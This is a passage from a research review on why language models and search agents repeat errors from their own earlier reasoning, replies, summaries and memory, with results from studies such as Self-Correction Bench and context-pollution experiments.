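Telling the model to check had almost no effect. Having it reason again nearly eliminated its tendency to follow the written trace. It then scored 86.6%, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning on the same evidence, but the generated text increased from 77 to 145 tokens per answer. On MuSiQue, the model followed the evidence 80.8% of the time when it reasoned again, compared with 9.8% when it was told to check.

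But the model had no room to check as instructed, because the old trace already filled its reasoning and it had to write the answer next. The result shows only that an instruction can't replace the work of checking. Checking itself may still help. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, the study of agents in physical or simulated surroundings, reports better task performance when agents explicitly estimate a belief, verify it against observations and update it.

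### Models that announce a second look

Letting a model continue reasoning isn't always enough. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, ran a similar experiment with models that read images. A model reasoned about an image, such as a geometry diagram or a chart. The researchers then replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let it continue.

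Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking normally answered 88.8% of the questions about the second image correctly. It got 34.1% right when it continued from its reasoning about the first image, and 85.4% right when the request to look again came as a new message from the user. In both of the latter cases the second image appeared before the old reasoning, so order can't explain the recovery.

The researchers tested what made the user's message effective. Inserting only the markers that separate a user's message from the model's response gave 37.9%. Adding an unusual warning within the response that the image had failed a check and needed inspection gave 47.8%. Only a new message with a meaningful request restored most of the accuracy.

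Models trained for long reasoning lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. The version of the same model without that training fell from 81.1% to 61.3%, a much smaller drop than the reasoning version's. Keeping more of the old reasoning steadily lowered accuracy. The 235-billion-parameter reasoning model lost more accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The change of image was artificial, since an image would not normally change while a model is reasoning. Even so, when the new image was completely unrelated to the first, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the change only 35.6% of the time without a new message, compared with 98.3% with one.

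In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted a correction partway through a model's reasoning on math and programming problems. The correction was the most recent text, and the model could continue reasoning for as long as it needed. Accuracy still fell by as much as 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and returned to the original problem.

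Some of that doubt was reasonable, because the correction appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where user messages don't normally appear, although the instructions had said to expect it. Part of the difficulty in this setting was accepting the source of the new information. Adding a few sentences in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user, removed the loss on two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on harder math and programming problems.

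### What the controlled tests leave out

The conflict in Li and colleagues' experiment is much simpler than one in a real search. They edited the evidence to contradict the trace, and selected traces that explicitly stated one of two competing answers. Qwen3-14B's traces averaged only 68 tokens, whereas an agent's mistaken belief may develop over many steps, with partial support from several pages. All the answers were short phrases, and the models that answered both ways were small.

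The strongest closed models are also hard to test in this way because the companies' interfaces don't let researchers insert text into a model's response. Shi and colleagues could test these models only with the new message. Gemini 3 Flash then scored 86.1%, close to its normal 88.5%, but that result doesn't show whether it would have corrected itself without the message.

### Search agents with a wrong answer in their history

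Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran the closest test on search agents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They asked four open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions without giving them any documents, and recorded their wrong answers. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation as an earlier response and supplied passages containing the correct answer. The models could reason before answering again.

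Three of the four models almost always corrected themselves. The table compares their accuracy when they had no earlier answer and when they had a confident wrong one, given the same passages in both cases.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 points | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 points | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | 3.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −16.1 points | 27.5% |

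These rates are far below those for continuation, probably in large part because the methods differ. The earlier response was a bare answer without reasoning, the evidence came after it, and the models could reason again. That is closer to the new-reasoning condition, in which Qwen3-14B followed the old trace only 4.4% of the time. But new reasoning doesn't protect every model. Nemotron repeated its earlier answer 7.5% of the time when that answer was worded as an uncertain guess.

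Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for up to 20 rounds after an uncertain wrong guess. The share of answers repeating the guess rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, on 100 questions each. These were mostly search failures rather than cases of overriding a retrieved fact, because most of the agents that repeated the guess had not read the page with the correct answer. Three of the ten Qwen3.5 agents had opened that page, and none of the 21 Nemotron agents had found it.

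When the researchers put the decisive passage into the context, Qwen3.5 answered 21 of 25 questions correctly with the wrong guess present and 23 without it. Nemotron answered only 9 of 26 correctly with the guess and 12 without it. In 19 of its 51 completed runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer, even though the passage had been in the context from the start.

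Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models on small collections of invented documents. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points because its searches found contrary documents much less often. When GPT-5.6 Sol did open a contrary document, it never gave the suggested answer. MiniMax M2.5 gave the suggested answer in 45% of the runs in which it had opened one.

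MiniMax's errors are closer to overriding evidence, but the collections also contained documents supporting the wrong answer, so an agent that chose that answer could have been following one source over another. The suggestion also came from the user rather than the agent. When agents wrote their own hypotheses before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax. Unlike the instruction in Li and colleagues' experiment, this one came before the search, so the agents could act on it.

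None of these studies compared continuation with a separate answer call at the end of a long search in which the agent had formed its own wrong conclusion. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studied agents that settle on an interpretation early, but it did not directly observe an agent rejecting a correction. The controlled experiments show that a written conclusion can override the evidence, but no one has measured how often this happens in long searches.

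## Whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself

A sentence that an agent wrote can differ from a retrieved page in several ways, and experiments on whether models favor their own text have tested different ones:

- Style: the text reads like something the model would write.
- Belief: the text states what the model would have answered without any documents.
- Turn: the text sits in the part of the context that holds the model's own output, rather than in a user's message or a tool result.
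- Label: another sentence tells the model that it wrote the text.

An agent's note that Eleanor de Bohun "seems to be the aunt" is in the model's style and appears in the model's turn. It may also match the model's belief, but it usually has no label. Of these features, placement in the model's turn has the best-documented effect, which mostly disappears when a new message asks the model to answer again.

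### Preference for generated passages

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested the effect of style in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each wrote a short background passage for each question, and a search engine supplied a Wikipedia passage of about the same length. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly from one passage and wrongly from the other. They then gave that model both passages in random order.

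The models answered 71% to 95% of the questions correctly when only the generated passage was right, but 15% to 22% when only the retrieved passage was right. They had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone.

Belief could explain this, because a model's passage often states what the model would have answered anyway. To test that explanation, the researchers selected questions where the generated passage, the retrieved passage and the model's answer without documents all disagreed. They measured the preference for generated text as:

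D = (g − r) / (g + r)

Here g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r is the share that match the retrieved one. D is 1 if the model always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one. On the question set NaturalQuestions, GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, so D was 0.68. D had been 0.66 before the selection, so agreement with the model's beliefs was not the main cause.

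The models also preferred passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own. On the selected questions, Llama-2-13B scored 0.58 with its own passages and 0.40 with GPT-3.5's.

Two other explanations had more support. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger when this difference was larger. The generated passages were also complete, whereas the search engine returned pieces of about 100 words cut from longer articles. When the researchers also cut the generated passages from longer texts, GPT-3.5's score on NaturalQuestions fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama-2-13B's fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Cutting only at the end of a sentence lowered the scores almost as much, so the missing content mattered more than the broken sentences.

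An agent's note can have both of these advantages. The note about Eleanor uses the question's word, "aunt", and states its claim in one sentence. The retrieved paragraph says that Mary is Eleanor's sister, so the model has to combine that with another fact.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reduced these advantages by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B paraphrase human-written passages. When two passages gave the same correct answer, the researchers asked each model which one it had used. Neither model showed a consistent preference for its own, although these reports may not reflect which passage the model relied on. In a second test, which didn't depend on self-reports, the human passage was right and the model's own paraphrase contained a false answer. The models followed the human passage 67% to 81% of the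 time.

The result changed when the models wrote passages directly from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 then chose its own passage 86% of the time on one question set and 75% on the other, while Llama-2-70B did so 38% and 57% of the time. At least for GPT-3.5, how closely a passage fit the question seems to have mattered more than whether the model wrote it.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison, using seven models including GPT-5.1. Each model wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, a model answered a question and, if it was right, read one of these arguments without being told which model had written it. The models then abandoned the right answer in 50.2% of cases when the argument was their own and in 48.6% when another model had written it. Qwen3.5-4B was persuaded 10 percentage points more often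 by its own arguments, while Llama-3.3-70B was persuaded 4 points more often by other models' arguments. Arguments in a model's own style therefore had no general advantage, but the study had no human-written arguments for comparison.

### Models that retrieve their own articles

A preference for generated text could also affect what people find online. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated systems in which a model retrieves articles it wrote and uses them to answer questions. The models became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). The research came from Graphite, which advises businesses on how to appear in AI search results.

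Graphite reports on its page about the research that 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. A single self-written article could cause collapse, because models cited their own articles disproportionately. This preference remained after the researchers accounted for the articles' quality.

These simulations can't separate the effect of style from the effect of belief, because an article the model wrote probably recommends what the model would have recommended anyway. The researchers list as future work an experiment in which one model retrieves another's articles, along with tests of agents that search. Until those experiments are run, the simulations can't show whether models favor their own text in particular or generated text in general. Collapse also means that answers become less varied, which doesn't necessarily make them false.

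### Errors in the model's own turn

An error can be much harder for a model to correct when it appears in the model's own turn than when it appears in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this on 14 open models that answer without a reasoning trace. In one condition, the software inserted an error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, into the model's response and let the model continue writing. In the other, the same error appeared in the user's message and the model wrote a new response.

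The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to mistakes that models had made in difficult math solutions. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct an error that it loses when the error moves from the user's message into its own turn. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%, which doesn't mean that they missed 64.5% of their errors.

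The inserted errors also make the effect look larger than it is for errors that models make naturally. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them again as outside input. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, whether the errors appeared in their own text or in the input.

Adding "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows average accuracy on the three sets of errors when the error was in the model's own turn. The last column gives results for the same model with reasoning turned on for the Qwen3 models, and for a related reasoning model for the other two.

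| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The models could therefore correct most of these errors but usually didn't start correcting them. Tsui attributes this to their training. In the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". Typical examples in two collections written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170 of these words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot also shrank on math, although very few of the examples were mathematical.

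Tsui also examined how two small models represent the difference internally. The average difference over many examples between a model's activations in the two conditions gives a direction that represents the speaker's role. In most tests, shifting the activations along this direction, toward those for a user's message, made both models correct more of the errors in their own turn. A shift of the same size in a random direction had little effect unless it was very large. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the speaker's-role direction, so it must work in another way.

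These results don't isolate the effect of authorship, because the model starts a new response when the error is in the user's message but continues an existing one when the error is in its own turn. Tsui couldn't vary role and position separately and therefore limits the claim to conversational role. The two conditions resemble the separate answer call and the continuation in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the order of the text accounted for most of the gap for two models.

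### Whether reasoning models still have the blind spot

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was slightly more accurate on both sets of longer math problems when the error was in its own turn. But a smaller Llama model with the same kind of training still had a 49% blind spot on trivial questions. Qwen3, though trained to reason, kept its blind spot when it answered with reasoning turned off.

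The reasoning models that Tsui tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They may also find some kinds of error more easily than others. A model can find a slip in arithmetic by rereading its own work, but a mistaken reading of a source may look consistent until the model returns to the source. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with changed images, models trained for long reasoning lost more accuracy than ordinary ones, even though they could continue reasoning.

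### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot arises when errors grow inside the model as it writes. They describe the model's internal state after token t as hₜ. The matrix Jₜ describes how a small change in the previous state affects hₜ, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over a whole text of T tokens:

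F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When F is applied repeatedly, small disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, but some persist or grow if ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. They report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with much smaller blind spots.

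The theory assumes the difference it is supposed to explain. It treats an error in the model's turn as a disturbance that spreads from state to state, but an error in the user's message as fixed input, even though a language model processes both as tokens in its context.

Its account of "Wait" also fails. Petrova and Vejsiu measure the strength of a correction word, κ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and claim that the word works if:

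κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1.31, the right-hand side is −0.13, so any word would work, even one unrelated to correction. The paper acknowledges that the threshold imposes no constraint when ρ is 1 or more, the range in which its theory predicts the blind spot. It explains why "Wait" works using ρ = 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot.

The reported data are also inconsistent. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but the separate figures for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. Tsui's explanation that ordinary training contains few corrections has much better support, because changing the training reduced the blind spot.

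### Labels that name the model as the author

Nikeghbal and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that it wrote an argument makes the argument more persuasive to it. They showed each model the same wrong arguments with and without a note that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

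| Model | No label | Labeled as the model's own | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

The label increased the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average. It was accurate but misleading, because it didn't mention that the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer. A model might reasonably take the label as a sign that it had reached a different conclusion after thinking about the question. The study also didn't test a label naming another author, so part of the effect could come from naming any source. The models ran with reasoning turned off.

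Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, did vary the stated source of a judgment. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and recorded the probability of each rating. They then told each model that it, the user or another AI had previously chosen a rating it didn't favor. The table shows how often three of the older models then gave that rating a higher probability than their original choice.

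| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models were much less responsive, adopting the rating 12% to 42% of the time when the prompt presented it as their own previous answer. The difference in adoption rate between ratings attributed to the model itself and those attributed to another AI was 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 points for Qwen-3.7-Max, compared with 74 points for GPT-4o.

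The prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", so either "Note that" or "your" could have caused the effect. Wang and Koch tested each separately on 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o adopted the rating 81% of the time with both, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough, and for two GPT-5.4 models neither mattered. Across the four models, only adding "your" had a clear effect.

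Wang and Koch then made a separate call that repeated the planted rating and argued for the model's original one. Seven of the models still favored the planted rating in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. Whom the prompt had named as the planted rating's author made no clear difference.

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so sticking to an earlier judgment is more defensible than it would be on a question of fact. The earlier answer attributed to the model was also invented, and the model had no way to check. Labels seem to matter most when nothing else in the context settles the question. When Li and colleagues labeled a trace as the model's own and also supplied the evidence, models followed the trace slightly less often.

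### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues replayed each model's own wrong answer as its earlier response, so the answer was both the model's belief and part of its own turn. After screening, they had 709 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 1,843 question-model pairs.

They varied the passages as well as the wording of the earlier answer. Some prompts had no passages, and some had passages on a related topic that contained neither the correct answer nor the model's wrong one. Others had extracts from relevant documents, either with or without the answer. The table shows how often the models repeated a wrong answer they had apparently stated with confidence, excluding responses that gave no single answer.

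| Model | No passages | Related passages only | Relevant extracts without the answer | Extracts with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.5% | 65.9% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.6% | 82.6% | 43.7% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 76.9% | 41.0% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 97.3% | 90.1% | 75.8% | 27.6% |

The quality of the evidence mattered far more than the model's earlier answer for every model except Nemotron. When the passages contained the answer, Nemotron lost 16.1 points of accuracy because it changed 102 correct answers to something else and corrected only 18 wrong ones. The models faced partly different questions, but on the 122 questions all four shared, Nemotron repeated its wrong answer 25 times and the others one to four times each.

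An earlier guess did more harm when the evidence was incomplete, because the model could repeat the guess instead of declining to answer. Given only related passages and no earlier answer, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. When its own earlier turn contained a confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of them. Nemotron almost never declined to answer, whatever the evidence.

#### The insisting user

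In another condition, the wrong answer came from the user, who claimed to be certain and asked the model to confirm it. When the passages contained the correct answer, this lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for Nemotron, 12.6 for gpt-oss, 3.5 for Qwen3.5 and 2.4 for Gemma. Nemotron repeated the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the wrong answer was its own and confidently stated.

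This comparison can't show whether models give more weight to users' claims than to their own, because the speaker, the wording and the request for confirmation all changed at once. The request for confirmation may also have changed what counted as an answer. In the cases where gpt-oss was right without the claim but failed with it, it declined to answer 34 times and adopted the claim 19 times. Some of the 34 may have been refusals to confirm the user's claim rather than failures to find the answer.

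Even so, the result makes it unlikely that Nemotron's errors come from favoring text it wrote itself. Nemotron may follow confident claims from anyone, but the study didn't test a confident statement from the user without the request.

#### The search runs

A test in which Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search more carefully separated the effect of who made a guess from the effect of its wording. With the usual wordings, the two agents adopted a wrong guess from the user in 20.3% of runs and a wrong guess in their own turn in 14.7%. With identical wording, the difference averaged zero across the two agents. Qwen3.5 adopted the user's guess 7 percentage points more often and Nemotron 7 points less often, but with 100 questions per agent, these differences could be due to chance.

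A correct guess in the conversation raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%, and both agents found more of the pages containing the answer. A wrong guess hardly changed which pages Qwen3.5 found. Those pages differed from the ones it found without a guess about as much as the pages from two runs without a guess differed from each other.

The agents' main difficulty in these runs was reaching the evidence. When searches returned 20 results instead of five, the share of pages containing the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy barely changed. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a source with the decisive passage in fewer than half of those runs. Putting that passage into the context, instead of an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points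 for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron.

The effect of a wrong guess also depended on the setup. Nemotron repeated the guess in 21 of the 100 original runs, but in none of 25 runs in the smaller set without added help. The questions, settings and scoring differed between the two sets, and 17 of those 25 runs ended without an answer the scoring software could read.

### Which kinds of authorship matter

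The evidence is strongest for an effect of the model's turn, but mainly while the model is still writing in it. In Tsui's experiment and in Li and colleagues' continuation condition, the model had to continue a text that already contained the mistake. When Pagadala and colleagues instead ended that text and supplied the evidence in a new message, three of their four models nearly always recovered. Who wrote the statement may therefore matter less than whether the model is completing the text that contains it.

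An agent's situation falls between these two. A tool result interrupts the model's writing, but the agent then resumes reasoning and usually answers without a new message from the user. The studies here don't show whether a tool result prompts a model to reconsider as effectively as a user's message does.

The experiments on prior knowledge showed that a model's beliefs also affect its answers, but replaying a model's own wrong answer can't show whether the model repeats it because of those beliefs or because the answer appears in its own earlier turn. Separating the two would require putting another model's wrong answer in the same place, with the same wording and evidence. If the model repeated that answer just as often, the position and wording would explain the effect, whether or not the model believed the answer.

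Labels can increase a statement's influence, especially in some older or smaller models, but an agent's notes often have no such label. The evidence for style as a separate cause is the weakest. The old preference for generated passages seems to come largely from how directly they address the question, so a retrieved page could have the same advantage if it stated the answer as plainly as the agent's note.

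## How a guess is repeated, summarized and saved as a fact

A guess can influence an agent long after the agent wrote it. Suppose an agent researching Humphrey's family writes in its reasoning that Eleanor de Bohun "seems to be the aunt". Its later reasoning may build on that remark. When the context fills up, the harness may summarize the remark as "Aunt: Eleanor de Bohun". If the agent saves that line to memory, a tool call in a later session may return it in the same form as a retrieved document. No study here has followed one guess through all of these steps, but researchers have measured several of them separately.

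### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors in a model's earlier output make new errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They measured it with a task that requires no searching or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words with a number for each. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

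Long runs would often go wrong even if the error rate stayed constant. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. This falls to 50% after H steps:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

With p = 0.99, H is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.95 it is about 14. In the experiment, however, the models' accuracy on single turns, p, fell as the runs went on.

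Either the length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy when the history contains no errors is due to length, and a further drop as the share of errors rises shows that the errors matter too. The scoring checked only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so starting from a wrong total didn't itself lower the score.

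Both causes had an effect, but larger models overcame only one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still lost accuracy as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

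With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning traces of earlier turns, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which may also explain the result. An agent's harness may keep earlier reasoning in the context, as Codex does, so thinking may protect agents less well from their earlier errors.

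Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy later fell sharply. It barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, but this works only for tasks like this one, where the model needs nothing older than the last total.

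Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because the researchers looked for any failure in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, and an agent that repeats a useless search isn't necessarily relying on a false belief.

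### A wrong value that persists

Repeating a guess repeats the same mistake, unlike self-conditioning, which raises the rate of new mistakes. Serval (2026) produced this repetition directly in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a long series of short records and numbered each one in its answer. After about 100 records, Serval altered one of the model's own answers so that its number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the altered number, and its count was still 10 too high about 20 records later.

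All the records were still in the context, so the model could have counted them again. Continuing from the last number is much easier, and it is usually correct. When each later message began with the correct count, the model went back to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. When it came before each record, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs, but made no counting errors when each message also included the correct count. Serval repeated the correct count every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether one correction would be enough. Most agents have no outside source that gives them the right value at every step, and a guess about a family relationship is harder to check than a count.

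### Earlier replies in a conversation

Models also carry over errors in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls this context pollution. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for grouping and displaying data, and later asked for t-SNE, a similar method, instead. The model kept a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new code. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code.

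*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) expresses context pollution as an inequality:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

U stands for the user's messages so far and A for the model's earlier replies. The left side is the probability of a correct response when the model sees both, and the right side is the probability when it sees only the user's messages. An ideal reasoner could ignore bad replies, so seeing them would never lower its accuracy. The inequality therefore describes a weakness in how models use their context. It holds only on average, and it can fail when the earlier replies contain something the model needs.

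Two of the paper's tests show this difference. In one, a simulated user revealed database questions piece by piece. GPT-5.4-mini answered 56.1% of 107 questions correctly when it saw the whole conversation, and 69.2% when the software removed its earlier replies. In the other, agents used tools to solve customers' phone problems, and removing their earlier turns also removed the tool results. Three models completed 68% to 79% of the tasks when they saw the whole conversation, and none when their earlier turns were removed.

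Huang and colleagues tried several ways of shortening the histories of real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, including GPT-5.2, responded to the users' later messages using the shortened histories, and GPT-5 compared each response with one based on the full history.

| What the model saw | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Similar or better |
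| Only the last exchange and the current message | Often similar |
| Only the user's messages | Somewhat lower |
| Only the current message | Much lower |

A model often needed little of the history, because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. Summaries made the responses more focused and about 25% shorter, which may partly explain why GPT-5 preferred them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's responses for context pollution and found it in 104 (14.3%). In most of these, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier approach despite a new instruction, or reused code that no longer fit. In 27 responses (3.7% of the total), it repeated a false fact from an earlier reply, which is the closest match to an agent relying on its own guess.

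The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested 96 of the polluted responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer found pollution in any of them. Length is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test doesn't measure how strongly the model relied on the replies, because a response can't repeat a false fact that has been removed. The replies came from the recorded conversations, not from GPT-5.2, so its errors show only that it builds on whatever appears as its earlier turn, not that it prefers its own work.

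A few passages probably account for most of the effect. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* removed 111 passages, one at a time, from the model's side of 30 conversations. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to accuracy, but removing any one of 16 passages changed it by at least 25 percentage points in one direction or the other. Chance alone would produce about nine changes that large.

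### What a summary keeps

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes compaction as a step that repeats throughout a run:

Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The compressor C, usually a language model, writes the new summary Mₜ from the fixed instructions P, the previous summary Mₜ₋₁, the history since that summary Hₜ, and the most recent interaction Rₜ. Mₜ is then the agent's only record of Hₜ, and the next summary builds on it. If "Aunt: Eleanor de Bohun" gets into a summary, the compressor can no longer compare it with the paragraph that identifies Eleanor as the mother when it writes the next one.

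A faithful summary of the history keeps its mistakes. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a model summarized the conversations about databases without being told to look for errors, and none of its 340 summaries flagged an error in the earlier replies. Accuracy with these summaries was 53.3% and 47.7% in two runs, no better than the 56.1% with the full history. Huang and colleagues' summaries may have done better because a single sentence leaves out most of a reply, including many of its mistakes. Their judge also compared the overall quality of responses, a looser standard than whether an answer is correct.

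A reviewer that reads the earlier replies can adopt their mistakes too. In the same paper, a separate model worked out what the user wanted and then looked for errors in the replies. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

| Set-up | Math | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| The reviewer works out the request from the user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
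| The reviewer also sees the earlier replies at that stage | 40% | 11% | 8% |

When the reviewer saw the replies too early, results on math and code were worse than with no review. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't solve the problem. These results come from single runs on small sets of difficult questions, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

A compressor also has to decide what to leave out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries kept the agent's goal and progress but dropped some rules that existed only in the context. The agent could reread its files but could not recover those rules.

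A hedge such as "seems to be" could plausibly disappear in the same way, because it takes up space and rarely looks important, but the study measured the loss of rules, not hedges. Some coding harnesses add a note about the summary as a whole. Claude Code's note warns the agent that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. Pi's note states only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Neither note identifies which statements came from a source and which the agent inferred.

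### An agent misled by its own goals and summaries

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that became fixated on false beliefs while playing *Pokémon Blue*. The harness replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed those summaries further every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it. The false belief probably came from what the model had learned about the remakes in training.

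Google's researchers call it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summaries. Because the information appeared in many places, it often took a very long time to correct. The agent repeated the same false statements and pursued irrelevant or impossible goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context to point out errors, but it sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations. A similar problem occurs with reviewers who see a model's earlier replies.

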